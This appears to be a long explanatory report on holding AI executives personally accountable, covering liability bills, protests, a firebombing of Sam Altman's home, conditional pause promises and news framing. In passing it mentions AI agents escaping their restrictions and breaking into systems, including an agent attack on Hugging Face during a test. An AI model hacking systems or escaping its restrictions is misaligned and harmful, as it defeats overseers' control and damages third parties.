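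The US Supreme Court may decide whether most of the remaining climate suits can proceed. In October 2026 it heard an appeal by ExxonMobil and Suncor against a suit brought by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reported that Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to those against tobacco and opioid companies, calling it "chapter three". Only eight justices are taking part, and a tie would let Boulder's suit continue. The court had not ruled as of 20 November, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026), and it has until the summer of 2027 to do so.

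The oil cases therefore can't yet show whether a settlement would work as it did for tobacco. The evidence for taxing emissions is better. In 2024 Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed studies of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes and found that most had cut the emissions they covered by 5% to 21%, or by 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' preference for striking results.

### A danger that the industry announces

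Tobacco and oil companies faced accusations of hiding the dangers of their products, whereas the leaders of AI companies warn publicly about theirs. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

Openly describing a danger makes a charge of fraud much harder to bring, because fraud requires deception. Boulder's lawyer told the Supreme Court that, under his deception claim, oil companies could keep producing "as much fossil fuels as they like", provided consumers knew the consequences. By the same reasoning, an AI company that had honestly described the danger could keep building.

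Warnings have protected companies before. American cigarette packs have carried health warnings since 1966, and for decades tobacco companies told juries that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. When the seven executives testified, the companies had never had to pay damages to a smoker. But this defense only works against people who chose to use the product. Someone who has never used ChatGPT hasn't accepted any risk from it, even if Altman has often warned the public.

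A company can also warn the public about a danger while lying about the details. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about nicotine even while cigarette packs carried warnings that smoking was dangerous. An AI company could likewise talk openly about extinction while concealing a failed safety test or an agent's escape from its restrictions. Fraud law could still apply if the company misled investors or customers about them.

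Recklessness fits better when someone has announced the danger. American criminal law usually defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors in the tobacco case had trouble proving what the executives believed, but Amodei has publicly estimated a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. A prosecutor would still have to connect a particular decision to actual harm and show that the risk was unjustifiable. Amodei could reply that his estimate covers the whole industry over many years, and that he took part to lower the risk.

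Using such statements against the people who make them may also lead executives to say less. In 1985 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson proposed moving sensitive research out of the company's files and abroad, where plaintiffs would have more trouble getting it. AI companies could decide not to estimate the danger at all. The public would then know less, and recklessness would be harder to prove.

The effect of openness on public anger is less clear. Much of the anger at tobacco executives came from a sense of betrayal, and an executive who warns people about his own product hasn't betrayed them in that way. Some people may find it worse that he knows the danger and continues, which was roughly Cal Newport's reaction to Anthropic's employees. The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation suggests that people can become alarmed without seeing secret documents, but alarm about a technology isn't the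 same as anger at the person selling it. Nobody has yet measured either effect for AI as carefully as Farrelly and colleagues did for the "truth" campaign.

Campaigners who want to copy the strategy used against tobacco executives can't reveal that AI is dangerous, because its makers have already said so. They would need to find a difference between what executives say and what their companies do. For example, an email in which a chief executive tells his lobbyists to block an audit law he has publicly praised would probably harm him more than another estimate of extinction risk.

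## Proposals to make AI executives personally liable

The tobacco companies paid for their deceptions, but their chief executives kept their own money and stayed out of prison. In the autumn of 2026, several American politicians, an economist and an investor in Anthropic proposed that AI executives instead be personally liable, meaning that civil or criminal responsibility would fall on them and not only on their companies.

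### How the law reaches a person inside a company

The simplest route to personal liability is direct fault. An officer who orders or takes part in a crime is personally guilty of it, even if he acted for his employer. Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy, which owned the West Virginia coal mine where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. A jury convicted him in 2015 of conspiring to break mine safety rules, and he served a year in prison. Prosecutors had his memos and recordings of his phone calls, evidence that few executives leave behind, but the jury still acquitted him of the more serious charges.

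An executive can also be at fault for failing to supervise. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors and officers must make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's most serious risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the leaders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, because the board had no system for hearing about food safety. But shareholders in such a case must prove bad faith, not just carelessness, and any damages go to the company instead of the victims. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement of a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX.

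The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes further. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972, after warning him in writing. Park said he had asked his staff, who told him the local manager was dealing with it. A jury convicted him, and a judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he hadn't done so.

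Courts have since imposed heavier sentences under the doctrine. Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, each received three months in jail, although the government had no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. An AI executive might argue that the race made him powerless, but he would probably fail. The defense depends on whether he could have stopped the violation at his own company, regardless of the consequences for him. Park, for example, could have closed the warehouse even if rival supermarkets had then taken his customers.

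The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies to food, drugs and some kinds of pollution because courts have read it into the relevant statutes or Congress has written it in. Before prosecutors could use it against the head of a frontier lab, Congress would have to create an offense that the executive was responsible for preventing.

### Why a fine on the company may not be enough

If California fined Anthropic $1 million, the maximum for one violation of its frontier AI law, each of the company's founders would bear about $13,000 of the fine, because each owns roughly 1.3% of the company. That stake is worth about $20 billion. A $1 billion fine would cost each founder about $13 million, less than a thousandth of the stake. If releasing a model early raised the share price by 1%, each founder would gain about $200 million.

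A fine on the company could still matter to an executive if it led the board to dismiss him, and one large enough to bankrupt the company would also make his shares worthless. Ordinary fines have neither effect. In a *Fortune* commentary, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) called them "just another line item".

Executives who are ordered to pay damages may not bear the cost themselves, because companies commonly agree to pay their officers' legal costs and buy insurance for the rest. Campaigners want criminal penalties partly because executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

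### The two bills

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, deals only with hacking by AI agents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules.

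| Bill | Who is liable | State of mind | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawley and Murphy** | Operators whose agents cause hacking damage or loss | Knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes the harm | Penalties under the federal hacking law |
| **Hawley and Murphy** | Developers who leave out reasonable safeguards | They knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | Criminal and civil liability |
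| **Sanders and Casar** | Certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies | Recklessness | A fine and up to 20 years in prison |
| **Sanders and Casar** | Companies | | Forced dissolution, and loss of assets linked to the violation |

Murphy said his bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. But a developer is usually a company, which can't go to prison. Unless the law also makes senior officers liable for the company's offense, prosecutors would have to prove the chief executive's own part in it. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, they would need evidence of what Altman knew and decided, as well as what the engineers running the test did.

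"Had reason to know" is a low standard for a crime, since a developer could meet it by overlooking something obvious. The hacking law already allows up to five years in prison for a first offense of breaking into a computer and recklessly causing serious damage. When Hawley previewed his plan, MeriTalk reported him saying it would increase criminal penalties.

The Sanders and Casar bill targets individuals more directly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, compares the 20-year maximum prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the prison terms would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and unaffiliated individuals, which suggests that an ordinary engineer at a lab would not face one. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty",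 which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as an order to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

Prosecutors could apply this bill's computing threshold much more easily than its definition based on human ability. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A company can count operations before it starts a training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that many, so the pause would cover most frontier work. It is much harder to tell when a system matches human ability across "a broad range" of tasks, and courts are reluctant to imprison people under a definition that defendants couldn't have applied in advance.

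The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted endorsements of the bill from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought the current path would most likely end in catastrophe. The article also said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Hawley's position is also at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

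Neither bill had become law by early November. Tom's Guide described the Sanders and Casar bill as still in committee, and Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis dated 9 November, treated the Hawley and Murphy bill as a proposal. In December 2026 both have little time left to pass, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

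### Drunk drivers and supplement makers

The economist Dean Baker argued in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that prosecutors could use existing criminal laws. He doubted that Trump's appointees would regulate AI well or prosecute its makers in the public interest, so he looked to the states. He thought the executives responsible should face prison if an AI system hacked a city's traffic lights and people died in the crashes. He compared them to drunk drivers, who know they are making an accident much more likely and drive anyway.

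Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. Under Baker's proposal, executives would mostly face punishment after a disaster, which is too late if the disaster is large enough. To copy drunk driving law, legislators would need an equivalent of the blood alcohol limit that companies could measure and police could enforce before anyone was hurt. The 10^25 threshold is such a limit, but it is based on the size of a training run, not on how carefully the company behaves.

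There is good evidence that punishment deters drunk drivers. In a 2015 study, the economist Benjamin Hansen compared drivers in Washington State whose breath tests fell just above the legal limit with drivers just below it. Those above the limit faced much harsher penalties and were about 17% less likely to be caught driving drunk again. But police stop thousands of drivers, so a drunk driver has a real chance of getting caught, while no chief executive of a frontier lab has yet faced charges over a dangerous model.

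In the *Fortune* commentary, Giorgos Tsetis argued from his experience running Nutrafol, a hair growth supplement company he co-founded, under the same food and drug law that prosecutors used against Park. He wrote that the risk of personal liability made him worry about problems beyond the tests on his safety checklist, and made him want to hear about problems early, before his managers could play them down.

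Tsetis would hold AI leaders liable only for specific conduct, such as releasing a system despite known serious risks, ignoring or underfunding their safety staff, or hiding problems from regulators. This is narrower than the rule in Park's case, since an executive who honestly believed his staff had fixed a problem would not be liable. Tsetis left open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. His evidence is one founder's account of his own good behavior, but his proposal would place a burden on the people who run two companies he invests in, Anthropic and xAI.

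### Rules that stop at the company

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois impose duties on companies. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also forbids misleading statements about those risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws fine the developer rather than the person who approved a misleading statement.

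Much of the Senate discussion has been about a duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims against companies (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In the House, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This could help people harmed by a product they never used. Anthropic's draft bill also places its requirements on companies.

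All these measures require more of the labs than the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal answered that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

Companies can also pass liability on by contract. Dickinson Wright noted that a major AI provider now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can shift the cost of a lawsuit to someone else, but not a criminal conviction.

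### The same penalty for every chief executive

People who explain the AI race by structure rather than agency could also support imprisoning executives, because a law that applied to Altman, Amodei and Hassabis alike would change the incentives of everyone in their position, including anyone who replaced them. Hawley defended his plan mainly on these grounds, predicting that companies would pay more attention to how they develop and train agents if they knew they would be liable.

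In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, racing scored one point more than restraint whatever the rival did. A personal penalty reverses that choice if it lowers the executive's expected score by more than one point. If an executive who races recklessly has a one in twenty chance of conviction, conviction must be worse for him than losing 20 points, which is five times the best score in the game. A fine that bad for a billionaire would be hard to design, but a long prison sentence might be bad enough.

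Personal liability would also help a cautious executive justify holding a model back to his investors. Today, they can object that someone bolder would have released it. If the law made release punishable by prison, a successor would face the same risk, so investors would gain less by replacing him. He could also be more confident that his rivals would hold back, because their leaders would face the same law.

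However, liability could leave AI companies with worse leaders. Some careful people would refuse a job that might put them in prison, and the job might go to someone who was sure that nothing would go wrong. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting executives who followed a clear set of precautions.

### Whether it works in other fields

Some of the best evidence on personal liability comes from nineteenth-century banks. Creditors of a New England banker could once claim property his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married afterwards. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran compared the two groups in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Finance*. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The difference was greatest where the wife was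 rich. Since a wedding date has little to do with a bank's business, this is fairly strong evidence that managers take fewer risks when they can lose their own money.

The results for financial reporting are more mixed. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts and allows up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying false ones. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that companies then inflated their profits less through accounting choices but more through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The act changed many rules at once, and the scandals alone might have made executives more careful, so certification may not explain all of the change in accounting.

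Convictions have also been hard to get. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's fraud, and several testified that he knew about it, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

The better evidence on workplace safety is about companies rather than individual executives. In 2012, Levine, Toffel and Johnson found that randomly assigned inspections in California reduced workplace injuries by about 9%. Blankenship's conviction may have made other mine owners more careful, but we can't tell from a single case. In 2016, Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime and found that most measures had little effect alone, but combinations did deter it. This suggests that the threat of prison would do more good alongside regular inspections of the labs than in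 place of them.

### Scapegoats, silence and moving abroad

Prosecutors may charge the wrong person. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, they charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot at Boeing, with misleading regulators. A jury acquitted him in 2022. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be the safety manager who signed the last test report. The rule in Park's case reduces this risk because it bases liability on authority rather than on who handled the problem last, but it can also convict a president whose staff misled him. Bills that require recklessness protect such a president better, but they also reward executives who deliberately avoid learning too much.

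Personal liability could make AI companies more secretive. Under the Hawley and Murphy bill, a lab that disclosed a break-in by its agents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, would help prove that it knew what the agents could do. Its lawyers might advise it to test less and write less down. At the September hearing where Hawley argued for liability, Chris Painter, who leads the testing group METR, asked companies to share more about such incidents. Aviation rules suggest a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty for it, though not for a crime. Congress could protect AI companies' reports in a similar way and punish concealment more severely than the original mistake.

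Causation would be the hardest thing to prove after a disaster. Hundreds of people work on a model, users give it instructions, and it may do something nobody intended. A defense lawyer could also argue that a rival's model would have done the same damage a month later. The Sanders and Casar bill largely avoids this problem by punishing any breach of the ban or pause, so prosecutors wouldn't have to connect the breach to a particular injury.

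Executives could also move their companies to a place with milder laws. In 2001, Nevada sharply reduced the personal liability of directors and officers. Barzuza and Smith found in 2014 that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely to have to correct their accounts, mainly because the law attracted companies that wanted the protection. But a company can reincorporate in Nevada without moving any employees, and doing so doesn't let it escape federal criminal law. To do that, a frontier lab would have to move its researchers and data centers abroad, and Congress could still make it an offense to sell an illegal model to American customers.

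No American law would change the incentives of the people running Chinese labs. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must not fall behind China. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but its pause would begin before any other country had agreed to pause.

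## Protests and hunger strikes aimed at AI executives

Campaigners against the AI race have put pressure on executives personally, without waiting for Congress. At the start of September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He delivered a letter urging Dario Amodei to halt frontier AI development at once, and lived on water, electrolytes and vitamins, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*.

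A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. In a statement that Remmelt (2025) reposted as *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter, but he asked for less than Reichstadter had. He wanted Demis Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would release no new frontier models if rival labs made the same promise.

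Neither lab responded right away. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Sheremet planned to continue without him. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days, according to Futurism, and Anthropic went on developing models.

Reichstadter and Trazzi disagreed, at least implicitly, about how free an executive is to act. Reichstadter asked for something Amodei could do alone, whatever the consequences for him, while Trazzi asked Hassabis to stop only once his competitors had agreed to stop too.

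### A subpoena on stage

On 3 November 2025, while Sam Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, an investigator for the city's public defender walked up and announced that he had a subpoena for Altman. The public defender's office represented members of the protest group Stop AI who faced trial for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and it considered Altman a potential witness.

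A subpoena orders someone to testify but doesn't accuse them of anything. Stop AI still hoped the trial would put the danger of extinction before a jury for the first time.

The group wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, and it blocks doors because it thinks the labs should stop now, even if their rivals don't. Compliance would be easy to check, since a lab has either stopped or it hasn't. But an executive who agreed would lose his company's place among the leading labs without knowing whether any other lab would stop too. Someone who accepts the structural explanation would expect every executive to refuse, so they would learn nothing about any of them from the refusal.

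### The marches of 2026

Trazzi made his narrower request in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race, leading a march on 21 March 2026 from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI. He counted nearly 200 people and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history, while Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, put the crowd outside Anthropic in the dozens. Three weeks earlier, more than 300 people had marched in London to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026), one of the organizers.

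The next San Francisco march, on 11 July, was larger. Financial Express (2026) reported about 400 people, although Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gave a lower figure, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Trazzi had invited 13 groups and passed on Scott Alexander's warning that about half the marchers would come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Some marchers feared extinction, and others were angry about rents, lost jobs or damage to the environment. A broad coalition can draw more people, but the range of grievances might have made it hard for an executive to tell which changes would satisfy the marchers.

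Trazzi asked the head of every major lab for one thing, a public commitment to pause the development of frontier models "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Under his proposal, people could keep using existing systems, but labs would stop training larger ones and move their researchers to safety work or to AI built for narrow purposes.

This demand combines the two explanations of the race. It calls for a personal decision from each of four named executives, Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis, but it assumes that none of them can safely stop alone, which is how the executives describe their own position. At the July march, Trazzi led obscene chants against Altman and Amodei, and also told the crowd, "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop."

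### Why the promise is cheap

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each lab gets 3 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. Suppose each lab can either make Trazzi's promise or refuse, and that any lab that makes it will keep it. If either refuses, both go on racing.

| | Lab B promises | Lab B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A promises** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Lab A refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

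If B promises, A's head gets 3 points by promising too and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, she gets 1 either way. Promising never leaves her worse off than refusing, even though in the original game racing was better for her whatever B did. A conditional promise changes the game because it removes the chance to race alone against a lab that has stopped.

An executive who says he races only because of his rivals should therefore be willing to make the promise. If he refuses, he may want to race for other reasons, such as profit or a belief that powerful AI should come soon. He may also refuse for a more innocent reason, such as thinking nobody could verify a pause or worrying that investors would read the promise as a warning about future revenue.

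Protesters would learn less from an executive's agreement than from a refusal. An executive who is certain that some other lab will hold out can freely promise to pause if every other lab does, because he will never have to pause. The condition gets harder to meet as more labs are included. If six labs each had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all six would agree only 53% of the time. At 70% each, the figure falls to 12%. Trazzi's version of the condition for the July march included China.

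### What Hassabis said

At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if the other labs paused too. He answered, "I think so." In its invitation to the March protest, Stop The AI Race (2026) treated his answer as a success for the London hunger strike, which had made the same request. The group wrote that "Demis has taken the first step" and asked the heads of the other labs to follow.

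The hunger strike may have led the journalist to ask, but nobody has shown that it changed Hassabis's mind, and he had long spoken in favor of caution. His answer in an interview also doesn't commit DeepMind to anything. In 2023 his boss, Sundar Pichai, declined to endorse a six-month pause. Fortune (2023) quoted Pichai as saying it wasn't "fully clear to me how you would do something like that today".

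Trazzi has made a similar point about other executives, arguing that saying what they "expect" to do doesn't commit them to doing it. By July, according to Financial Express, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly responded to his demand.

Hassabis did become more specific that month. Semafor reported that he wanted an American standards body to receive new models 30 days before launch, and that he said the labs could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. Trazzi's pause would begin as soon as everyone had agreed to it, but Hassabis's slowdown would require evidence of danger. Labs could therefore follow his proposal and still race for years if the tests found nothing alarming.

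### What would make it credible

The table assumes that both labs keep their word, but a lab that cheats while its rival has stopped gets 4 points instead of 3. Suppose auditors catch a cheater with probability q, early enough for the other lab to resume racing, so that the cheater gets only 1 point. Cheating is then worth q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q. Keeping the promise is better if q exceeds one third.

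The auditors must catch cheaters much more often if winning is worth more. If racing alone scored 10 points, they would need to catch a cheater more than 78% of the time.

Weak auditing also makes the promise riskier than it first appeared. An honest lab loses nothing if its rivals refuse, but it gets 0 points if a rival agrees and then trains a model in secret.

The invitation to the March protest called for independent auditors to check that labs were complying. Auditors would need access to data centers and records of computing use, since a lab can hide a training run much more easily than a product. Anthropic has agreed to admit evaluators to its offices, and they could do part of this work at that company. A serious promise to pause would also have to specify which labs must join, what work must stop, and when the pause ends. A board could make the promise more binding by formally adopting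 it.

Trazzi told Campbell he thought "we can enforce this pausing of AI" once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause. A cautious executive might want to settle enforcement first, and refuse to promise a pause until he had seen how the auditors would work. In the meantime, he could still fund the auditing research or publish the conditions that would satisfy him.

### From chief executives to governments

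By autumn the marchers were asking politicians for help. On 17 September, five days after Amodei published his plan for pacing the industry, Trazzi's group marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall. It asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reported that the marchers also urged the labs' employees to quit. Trazzi explained that Amodei and Altman had asked the federal government to intervene and got no answer. Even a willing mayor could have done little, because companies with offices in San Francisco can train their models in data centers elsewhere.

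*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) counted about two dozen people at that march. About as many stood outside OpenAI on 20 October during a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) described the walkout's organizer, Irreplaceable, as a new nonprofit whose founders include climate activists and union leaders. The walkout's demands were addressed to Congress.

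On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI to call for a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet the following week. One protester, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, argued that any lab or country that slowed down alone would let a rival take the lead. The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities worldwide.

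Days later, protesters stood outside Anthropic as its shares began trading. Africanews' *US* (2026) reported that they wanted strict government regulation and opposed letting AI systems improve themselves. In London, hundreds more joined a Pause AI UK march in late November to demand a pause, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

The protesters kept going to the labs' offices, where cameras and employees would see them, but asked people other than the executives to act. This follows from their own view of the race, because if executives can't stop unless their rivals do, and won't promise to stop together, the protesters need someone who can compel all of them. The drawback is that a chief executive can ignore a demand for a treaty more easily than a question about what he would personally promise.

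### Violence and threats

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate alight. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that state prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and that he also faced federal charges.

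The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty, as Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. In July, with the charges still untried, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

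Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot from a car near the same house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reported that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, an offense that doesn't by itself suggest they were trying to hurt Altman.

In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from a man associated with Stop AI. The group said that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police.

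PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack on Altman's home. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that the suspect had been active on a PauseAI chat forum two years earlier, though it was unclear what led him to violence. Stop the AI Race had said before its March protest that it would be nonviolent.

### Whether personal blame encourages violence

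After the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Prosecutors say the suspect was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. Someone who believes a few people are about to kill everyone might conclude that violence against those people is self-defense.

The suspect's papers also discussed "our impending extinction", a claim about the technology rather than anyone's character. Lab leaders have made similar warnings. If such warnings can move an unstable person to violence, the danger would remain even if campaigners stopped blaming executives. One case can't show which belief mattered, or whether either did, especially if the defense is right about his mental state.

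In a 2014 article, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe reported experiments in which even mild violent metaphors, such as a politician's promise to "fight", increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. But he measured that support through surveys, and very few people who express it ever attack anyone. Because he was studying violent metaphors, his results also don't show that it is dangerous to say Altman made a bad decision.

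Campaigners could use the structural explanation more often to argue against violence. If investors and rivals would push any successor to race, attacking a chief executive wouldn't slow the race, and it would be wrong even if it did. But people can also blame an executive without endangering him, by criticizing a particular release or broken promise, or by protesting at his office without sharing his home address. Obscene chants three months after a firebombing are harder to defend because they add nothing to the case against him.

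### What protests achieve

In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff had people read about protesters from various movements. Participants supported a movement less when its members did things like block a highway or vandalize property. In five of the six experiments, they also became less sympathetic to its cause.

Radical tactics may benefit other groups in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants judged a moderate group after reading about a more radical one. The description of the moderate group never changed, but people supported it more when the radical group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates seemed less extreme. A radical aim alone didn't have this effect.

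If that result holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades might make Trazzi's marches look reasonable, but its call for a permanent ban would not. However, participants in an experiment read a clear description of two separate groups, while news readers may not distinguish PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race. A report that links a suspect to one group's forum could therefore damage all three.

A study of a real protest in Britain found a similar but smaller effect. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the disruption, so other news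 that month may explain part of the change.

Outside the laboratory, violent protests have also won less support than nonviolent ones. In a 2020 study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points.

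Peaceful rallies can also change votes if enough people come. Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained on 15 April 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States, with places that stayed dry. Rain kept people at home, and where it fell was unrelated to local politics. In the dry places, the movement grew stronger and Republicans won more votes the next year. Each additional protester produced well over one additional vote. But those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people in total, while the largest San Francisco march drew about 400.

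Companies may notice smaller protests. King and Soule studied protests against American corporations from 1962 to 1990 and found that share prices fell by up to about 1% around the time of a protest. Anthropic now has a share price, but a drop that small would probably be hard to distinguish from its ordinary daily movements.

None of these studies concerned AI. Polls suggest that most people already share the marchers' basic aim. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that position. Its survey didn't ask about the protesters, and people who want AI to slow down may still dislike a crowd swearing at Sam Altman.

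## Founders and systems in reporting on AI

Most people with an opinion about Sam Altman formed it from news coverage. A reporter can write about the AI race as a story about him, or as a story about investors, chips and rival companies. Both may be accurate, but they may lead readers to blame different people.

### Iyengar's experiments

In the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested how television news affects blame. His book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) distinguishes episodic stories, which show one person or event, from thematic stories, which describe general conditions. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares the two to a portrait and a landscape. An episodic story about poverty might follow one family that can't pay its heating bill, while a thematic one might report the national poverty rate and cuts to benefits.

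Iyengar ran the experiments in Suffolk County, New York, between June 1985 and September 1987, according to Gross (2007), a master's thesis on news coverage. Each viewer watched seven stories, one of which Iyengar varied, and then answered open-ended questions, according to a student's notes on *Television News and Citizens’ Explanations of National Affairs*. Viewers who saw a thematic story about poverty tended to blame society, while those who saw a story about a poor person tended to blame the poor. Iyengar also counted network news stories from 1981 to 1986 and found that about two-thirds of poverty stories and 89% of crime stories were episodic. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) argued that episodic coverage hides political leaders' part in national problems.

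*Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) points out that Iyengar used real broadcasts in his experiments, so the episodic and thematic versions differed in more than whether they showed a person. The results also varied widely between issues. The poverty results were in the expected direction but weren't statistically significant, according to *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes* (Springer and Harwood, 2014).

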